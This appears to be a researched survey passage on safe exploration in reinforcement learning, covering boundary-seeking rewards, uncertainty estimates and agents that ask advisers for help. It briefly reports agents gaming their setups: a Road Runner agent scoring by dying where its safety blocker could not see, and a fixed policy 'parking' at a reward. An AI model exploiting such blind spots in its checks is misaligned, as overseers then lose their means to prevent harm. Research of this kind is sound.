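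PLS adjusts only two numbers, so it needs far fewer trials than a method that retrains a network, but it is also less able to discover new behaviour. The theory that justifies the Gaussian process assumes the environment is nearly deterministic and the data include trajectories with roughly the target totals. The corridor recordings contain no trajectory that earns as much as walking to position 7, so the theory does not cover a request for that return.

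### Exploring the boundary with a fixed policy

Updating a neural network during deployment can change its behaviour in unexpected ways. Roknilamouki and colleagues therefore train an exploratory policy in a simulator and keep it fixed during deployment. Engineers can test the policy before deploying it, then use the data it collects to improve the simulator or train the next policy.

One approach uses a function U(s), assumed to give an upper limit on how wrong the simulator could be in state s. The agent tries to explore states where U(s) equals a chosen moderate level, U_mid. There it can still learn something, but it should also be able to recover.

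Giving the highest reward at states where U equals U_mid would let an agent collect that reward forever by stopping at the first such state it reaches. Roknilamouki and colleagues call this "parking". An agent that keeps learning would become less uncertain about that state and move on, but a fixed policy has no such reason to leave.

Rewarding each increase in uncertainty doesn't solve the problem either. Along the boundary U stays constant, so the total reward for moving along it is zero. The researchers therefore add a reward for moving sideways:

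extra reward = α(s) ∇U(s) · Δs + β(s) (W∇U(s)) · Δs.

Here Δs is the agent's movement and ∇U(s) points in the direction where uncertainty rises fastest. In two dimensions, the matrix W rotates this direction by 90 degrees, so it points along the boundary. The weights are α = tanh(U_mid − U) and β = 1 − |tanh(U_mid − U)|. If U is 0.5 below U_mid, α is 0.46 and β is 0.54, so the agent earns reward for moving both towards the boundary and sideways. At the boundary, α is 0 and β is 1, so only sideways movement earns extra reward. Beyond it, α is negative, so the agent earns reward for turning back.

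In a simulated navigation task, the new reward made the agent circle the uncertain region before heading for its goal. An agent rewarded only for being at the boundary stayed near a small part of it. The task was two-dimensional and the researchers supplied the uncertainty function, so the experiment tested the agent's movement but not the harder problem of estimating uncertainty.

In more than two dimensions, there are many sideways directions, and the agent may keep circling along one narrow path. Our one-dimensional corridor has no sideways direction, so the extra reward would only draw the robot to a single point. The extra reward also only discourages the agent from going too far, so a large enough task reward beyond the boundary could outweigh it.

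### Do neural networks meet the assumptions?

The theorems rely on constants that are hard to obtain for a neural network. SOOPER's proof sets the price of uncertainty to

λ = [γ / (1 − γ)] · (1 + √m) · β / σ_noise

when costs and the kernel are no larger than 1. Here m is the number of state dimensions, β sets the width of the error bars, and σ_noise is the standard deviation of the environment's noise. With γ = 0.9, one dimension, β = 2 and noise of 10 centimetres, λ is 360 per metre. An uncertainty of only 1 millimetre at every step would then add 3.6 to the estimated cost, which is more than three times the budget in the switching example. At the start of an episode, the exploring policy would never get to act.

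In the experiments, Wendl and colleagues treated λ as an adjustable setting. Raising it kept the agent within its limit more reliably but reduced its reward. Some of their tasks break the smoothness assumption. In the navigation task, for example, the cost jumps from 0 to 1 when the robot enters a hazard zone.

Calibrated uncertainty is even harder to obtain. According to *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026), an agent can guarantee safety by preparing for every outcome possible under its model, provided the true outcome is always among them. SOOPER's practical version estimates uncertainty from the disagreement between neural networks. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) supports using this disagreement to identify where a model is inaccurate, but only if the networks are flexible enough to represent the environment.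 As in MOReL, networks trained on the same recordings may also make the same wrong prediction.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a model that is well calibrated on average may still be poorly calibrated in rare situations that are critical for safety. If its error bars contain the truth in 99% of states and 1% of states are near a hazard, the error bars could be wrong in every state near a hazard. Testing them on held-out recordings can't rule this out when the recordings contain no such states.

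Some recent methods make uncertainty easier to handle but don't remove this problem. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) requires a policy to satisfy the safety limit in each of a finite number of sampled models. The paper proves safety under regularity conditions and reports safe exploration on real robots, but it also uses neural network ensembles for complex tasks. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a safety filter that counts it as a failure if the agent leaves the region where the ensemble's uncertainty is low. The agent recalculates that region as it learns, using rules of thumb to set the uncertainty threshold.

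The assumption of a safe fallback may be the easiest to check from the agent's usual starting states, since engineers can test the prior policy there before exploration begins. But SOOPER requires the policy to remain safe from the unfamiliar states where exploration may leave the agent, which those tests don't cover. Wendl and colleagues found that SOOPER stayed safe with three prior policies of differing caution, all cautious enough for the simulator's errors. In the corridor, a policy that walks the robot back to position 4 is not a safe fallback if the floor at position 6 holds the robot once but gives way when it turns round.

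## What if the agent can ask for help in unfamiliar states?

Engineers have to choose a fallback policy before exploration begins, but an adviser can respond to the state the agent is in. Suppose the corridor robot stops at position 4 and asks an engineer what to do. The engineer tells it to step forward in the original corridor, but to stay in the second corridor, where the floor gives way at 5. The robot could not have learned from its recordings which action was safe, and by asking it finds out without stepping onto 5.

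### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Ordinary trial and error works when later successes can make up for early mistakes. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a "Heaven or Hell" problem to show how it can fail. The agent has two actions, one that leads permanently to high reward and one that leads permanently to low reward. If nothing distinguishes the actions beforehand, the agent can only guess.

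Most theory avoids this problem by assuming that the agent starts afresh after each episode or can get from any state to any other. Some researchers judge an agent only by what it does from its current state onwards. By that standard, an agent stuck in Hell is doing as well as possible, because all its actions are equally bad. Plaut and colleagues compare the agent's total reward with what the adviser would have earned from the same starting state, so entering Hell counts as a failure.

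### Local generalisation

If the adviser had to answer at every step, the agent would never become self-sufficient. To ask less often, it has to apply old answers to new states. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, call the assumption that allows this local generalisation. Let m(s) be the action the adviser would take in state s, and let p(s, a) be the chance that action a in state s avoids a catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm. For any two states s and s′, the assumption is

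|p(s, m(s)) − p(s, m(s′))| ≤ L · dist(s, s′).

Both probabilities are for state s, one when the agent follows the adviser's answer there and the other when it follows the answer given in s′. If L is 0.1 per metre, following advice from half a metre away adds at most 5 percentage points of risk.

The Lipschitz assumption used earlier to certify states would instead compare the same action in two states:

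|p(s, a) − p(s′, a)| ≤ L · dist(s, s′).

Neither assumption implies the other. If a floor suddenly becomes slippery, the risk of every action may jump there, which breaks the Lipschitz assumption. But if walking slowly is the best action on both sides, the adviser recommends it on both, and local generalisation holds. Conversely, suppose one action is safe everywhere and another fails half the time everywhere. The risks then satisfy the Lipschitz assumption with L = 0, but an erratic adviser could still recommend the safe action in one state and the risky one a millimetre away, which would break local generalisation.

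If the adviser always chooses the safest action, the Lipschitz assumption with constant L does imply local generalisation with constant 2L:

p(s, m(s′)) ≥ p(s′, m(s′)) − L · dist(s, s′)
≥ p(s′, m(s)) − L · dist(s, s′)
≥ p(s, m(s)) − 2L · dist(s, s′).

The middle line holds because m(s′) is the safest action in s′, and the other two follow from the Lipschitz assumption.

### When the agent asks

The agent begins with a set of candidate policies, one of which is the adviser's, but it doesn't know which. It gives each candidate a weight. At every step, the 2025 algorithm works as follows:

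1. Propose an action at random, favouring actions that candidates with high weights would take.
2. Find the nearest stored state in which the adviser recommended that same action.
3. If that state is further away than a threshold ε, ask the adviser, follow the answer and store it.
4. Otherwise, take the proposed action.
5. With a small fixed probability, consult the adviser anyway and lower the weights of candidates that disagree with the answer.

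Suppose the corridor floor now weakens gradually beyond position 7, with the chance of cracking it rising by 10 percentage points per metre. The engineer recommends stepping one metre forward from positions up to 6 and staying put beyond that. Local generalisation then holds with L = 0.1. The robot has stored the answer "forward" at positions 2, 4 and 5.8, and "stay" at 6.5. With a threshold of half a metre, the robot behaves as follows.

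| Position | Proposed action | Nearest matching answer | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | forward | at 4 | 0.3 | steps forward |
| 5 | forward | at 5.8 | 0.8 | asks |
| 6.2 | stay | at 6.5 | 0.3 | stays |
| 6.2 | forward | at 5.8 | 0.4 | steps forward |

The last row shows a mistake, because the engineer would have told the robot to stay at 6.2. Instead, it steps to 7.2, where the floor has a 2% chance of cracking. That risk is within the 4% that local generalisation allows for advice from 0.4 metres away.

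On the original floor, which always cracks beyond 7, the same step would have been a disaster. No value of L covers that floor, because a step forward is safe from 6 but not from any point beyond it. Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case in medicine, where the risk of cancer might jump once a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 millimetres. They argue that a good description of the state would place spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres far apart. The agent must be able to measure the distance to the nearest relevant stored state, but it doesn't need to know that description or L.

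### Why harm and questions can both become rarer

The proof separately bounds the number of mistakes and the risk each one adds. The weights limit how often the agent's action differs from the adviser's. When the actions differ, the adviser has recommended the agent's action in some state within ε of the current one, so the mistake adds at most Lε to the risk.

Let T be the number of steps and n the number of dimensions of the state. The 2025 algorithm sets ε to T^(−1/(n+1)). Leaving out logarithms and factors for the complexity of the policy class and the spread of the states, the bounds are

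total added risk: L · T^(−1/(2n+2)), and number of questions: T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

The table shows what this means in one dimension.

| Steps | Threshold ε | Mistakes | Added risk per mistake | Total added risk | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.01 L | 0.1 L | 1,000 (10% of steps) |
| 100 million | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.0001 L | 0.01 L | 1 million (1% of steps) |

Over the longer run the agent makes more mistakes, but each one adds so much less risk that the total risk falls. The total matters because small risks at each step add up. The 2024 algorithm has a similar guarantee. Its total added risk is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)), and it asks on the order of T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) questions.

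The agent asks for help only when no relevant stored state is nearby, but stored states can still lie less than ε apart. If the agent proposes "forward" near a state stored with "stay", it asks again, and the adviser may repeat "stay". That happens only when the proposal was wrong, so the limit on wrong proposals also limits these repeated questions.

High-dimensional state spaces are a serious obstacle. Halving the share of steps on which the agent asks for help requires a run 16 times as long in one dimension and about 4 million times as long in ten. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an initial offline dataset could reduce the number of questions considerably. With the corridor recordings, for instance, the robot could avoid asking about positions up to 4.

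### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

The 2024 paper covers only avoiding catastrophe and leaves open whether an agent could also earn high reward. The 2025 paper proves that it can, in environments with infinitely many states, irreversible actions and no resets. It uses the same algorithm but requires local generalisation to hold for the probabilities of the next state as well.

To prove this, Plaut and colleagues consider the reward the adviser would get in the states that the agent visits. Part of the agent's shortfall comes from choosing worse actions in those states, and the rest from reaching worse states than the adviser would have. A mistake within ε of a matching answer changes the probabilities of the next state by at most Lε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, being in the wrong state lowers the reward by at most 1 per step for the rest of the run. The shortfall from reaching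 worse states is therefore at most T times the bound on total added risk. In the table's two cases, this bound averages 0.1 L and 0.01 L per step.

The agent thus approaches the adviser's performance while asking less and less often. The guarantee requires a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn, and the algorithm would take too much computation to be practical.

### Why both assumptions are needed

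Without local generalisation, an agent that can ask for help may still fail, even if the adviser's policy is very simple. Suppose states are random points on a line divided into 10,000 equal sections. The adviser recommends action B in one secret section and action A everywhere else, and any deviation is fatal. An agent that asks 100 questions in a million steps has at most a 1% chance of asking about the secret section, yet it will pass through that section about 100 times. If it always takes A where it hasn't asked, it fails on its first visit there. If it tries B somewhere, it has almost certainly picked the wrong section. Either way, it fails about 99% of the time, while the adviser never fails. Plaut and colleagues prove that the chance of failure approaches 100% for any algorithm that asks on a vanishing share of steps.

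Local generalisation alone is not enough either if the adviser's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Suppose the right action now varies unpredictably between the 10,000 sections, and L is 1 for a line of length 1. A wrong action adds a risk of only 1 in 40,000 on average. But an agent that has asked about 100 sections must guess in nearly all the others, so it makes about half a million mistakes in a million steps. Its chance of getting through them all is about four in a million. The positive results therefore also require a policy class simple enough to learn.

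### Can agents recognise unfamiliar states?

The theorems assume that the agent measures distances between states perfectly. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested how well a real agent recognises unfamiliar states. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, so the agent learned to run right. In the test the coin could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it. The agent could ask for help from a second agent that had trained with the coin in varying places.

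At first, the agent asked for help whenever it was unsure which action to take. This improved its performance at every rate of asking, but it mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin in an unusual place. Deep SVDD, a neural network method for detecting anomalies, did better when it used the agent's internal features. But asking at random times did about as well as Deep SVDD and clearly better than asking when unsure, because random questions came earlier in the game, when the adviser could still guide the agent to the coin.

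To find out how much better the agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers in the test environment to decide when to ask for help. One received the game screen as input and asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The other received only the agent's internal features and asked 6.1% of the time with the coin visible and 13.4% without it, mainly near ledges. The agent's network had apparently never learned to represent the coin, because running right was enough during training. A detector that relies on a network's internal features can't identify an unusual state if the network doesn't represent the feature that makes the state unusual.

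A larger test in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) supports this caution. It compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid worlds, video games and simulated robot tasks. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking for help at random was again among the strongest. Deep SVDD's advantage over simple confidence scores in CoinRun did not hold generally, as the scores beat it in 10 environments. In 10 environments, a controller trained under test conditions did much better than the best practical method.

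Asking for help at random does well in these games partly because failing to ask at any one step rarely decides the outcome. But if a danger lasted only one step, an agent that asks on a random 10% of steps would fail to ask for help during it 90% of the time.

Language-model agents have a related problem in deciding when to ask for help. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed three to five essential pieces of information from each of 300 programming and database tasks. An agent could get each piece back by asking a specific question. The models solved 75–89% of the tasks within three attempts when given all the information, but only 4–24% when they had to decide when to ask for it. On the software tasks, no model asked about more than half of the missing pieces. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude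 Opus 4.6.

Many of the gaps became visible only after work had begun. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of them with access to the database, but only 11% from the task description alone. An agent facing an irreversible step may not get the chance to find gaps this way. More encouragingly, training a smaller model to ask relevant questions improved both its questions and its results, and the gains carried over between the two kinds of task.

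Other recent systems also learn when to ask. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) reports that a learned rule improved a robot's exploration with fewer alerts and less work for its operators, in simulation and with real users. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) trains agents to decide when to consult a stronger model, but they learned to do so in only 4–9 of 24 types of situation. On one set of customer-service-style dialogue tasks, all the situations missing from training had explicit signs of error. A learned rule for asking can therefore have the same gaps in its data as the agent it is meant to protect.

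Some systems ask for help only after they fail. The agent in *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) asks an expert after more than three failures in a row. This saves the expert's time when failures are harmless, but the corridor robot would crack the floor on its first failure.

### The cost and limits of advice

If the agent can't judge when to ask, a human can watch every step. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched agents learn three Atari games for about four and a half hours and blocked every action that would have caused a designated catastrophe. A neural network then learned to imitate these decisions and took over. It prevented all catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders and reduced them by a factor of 50 in Road Runner.

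An earlier version of the Road Runner blocker failed after 16 million frames, when the agent learned to earn more points by dying in a part of the screen where the blocker didn't detect the danger. The human labels also contained mistakes. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained the blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time required as

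time per observation × observations per catastrophe × number of catastrophes needed.

For Pong this was 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per attempted catastrophe × 120 examples, or a little over four hours. As with recordings, examples of danger became rare once the agent behaved carefully. After it had learned to avoid the danger, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations, so collecting the same 120 examples would take about 110 days.

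An adviser's habits also limit what an agent can learn. *Ask to Learn* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that starts with offline data and can ask about any state at any stage of a task. A collaborator chooses an action there, and a simulator returns the result. If the collaborator never chooses a certain action in some state, further questions provide no new data about that action there, so the learner may never confirm which policy is best. When the learner could reach the target accuracy, choosing the questions that would best separate the remaining candidate policies required 3 to 22 times fewer questions than simpler strategies. The approach also depends on the simulator's accuracy. If the simulator is wrong about the floor at position 8, asking it is no safer than trusting a learned model.

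The guarantees of Plaut and colleagues allow for an imperfect adviser, but ensure only that the agent's performance approaches the adviser's. If the adviser has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent may have about the same chance. Plaut and colleagues also describe a 2019 result by Kosoy, which shows that in environments with finitely many states, the agent can eventually do better than its adviser if the adviser takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one.

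When no adviser is available, the agent may still have the option of doing nothing. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that can either follow an existing policy or abstain for a reward of zero. The policy works well in familiar situations, but its reward can be arbitrarily negative elsewhere. If this reward is Lipschitz, the agent can learn safely by acting only in situations close enough to familiar ones that a mistake can lose only a limited amount of reward. But it learns nothing by abstaining, and if every situation is far from familiar ones, no algorithm can learn when acting would be worthwhile. Abstaining also has to be safe, which it isn't for a robot already moving too fast to stop before the weak floor.
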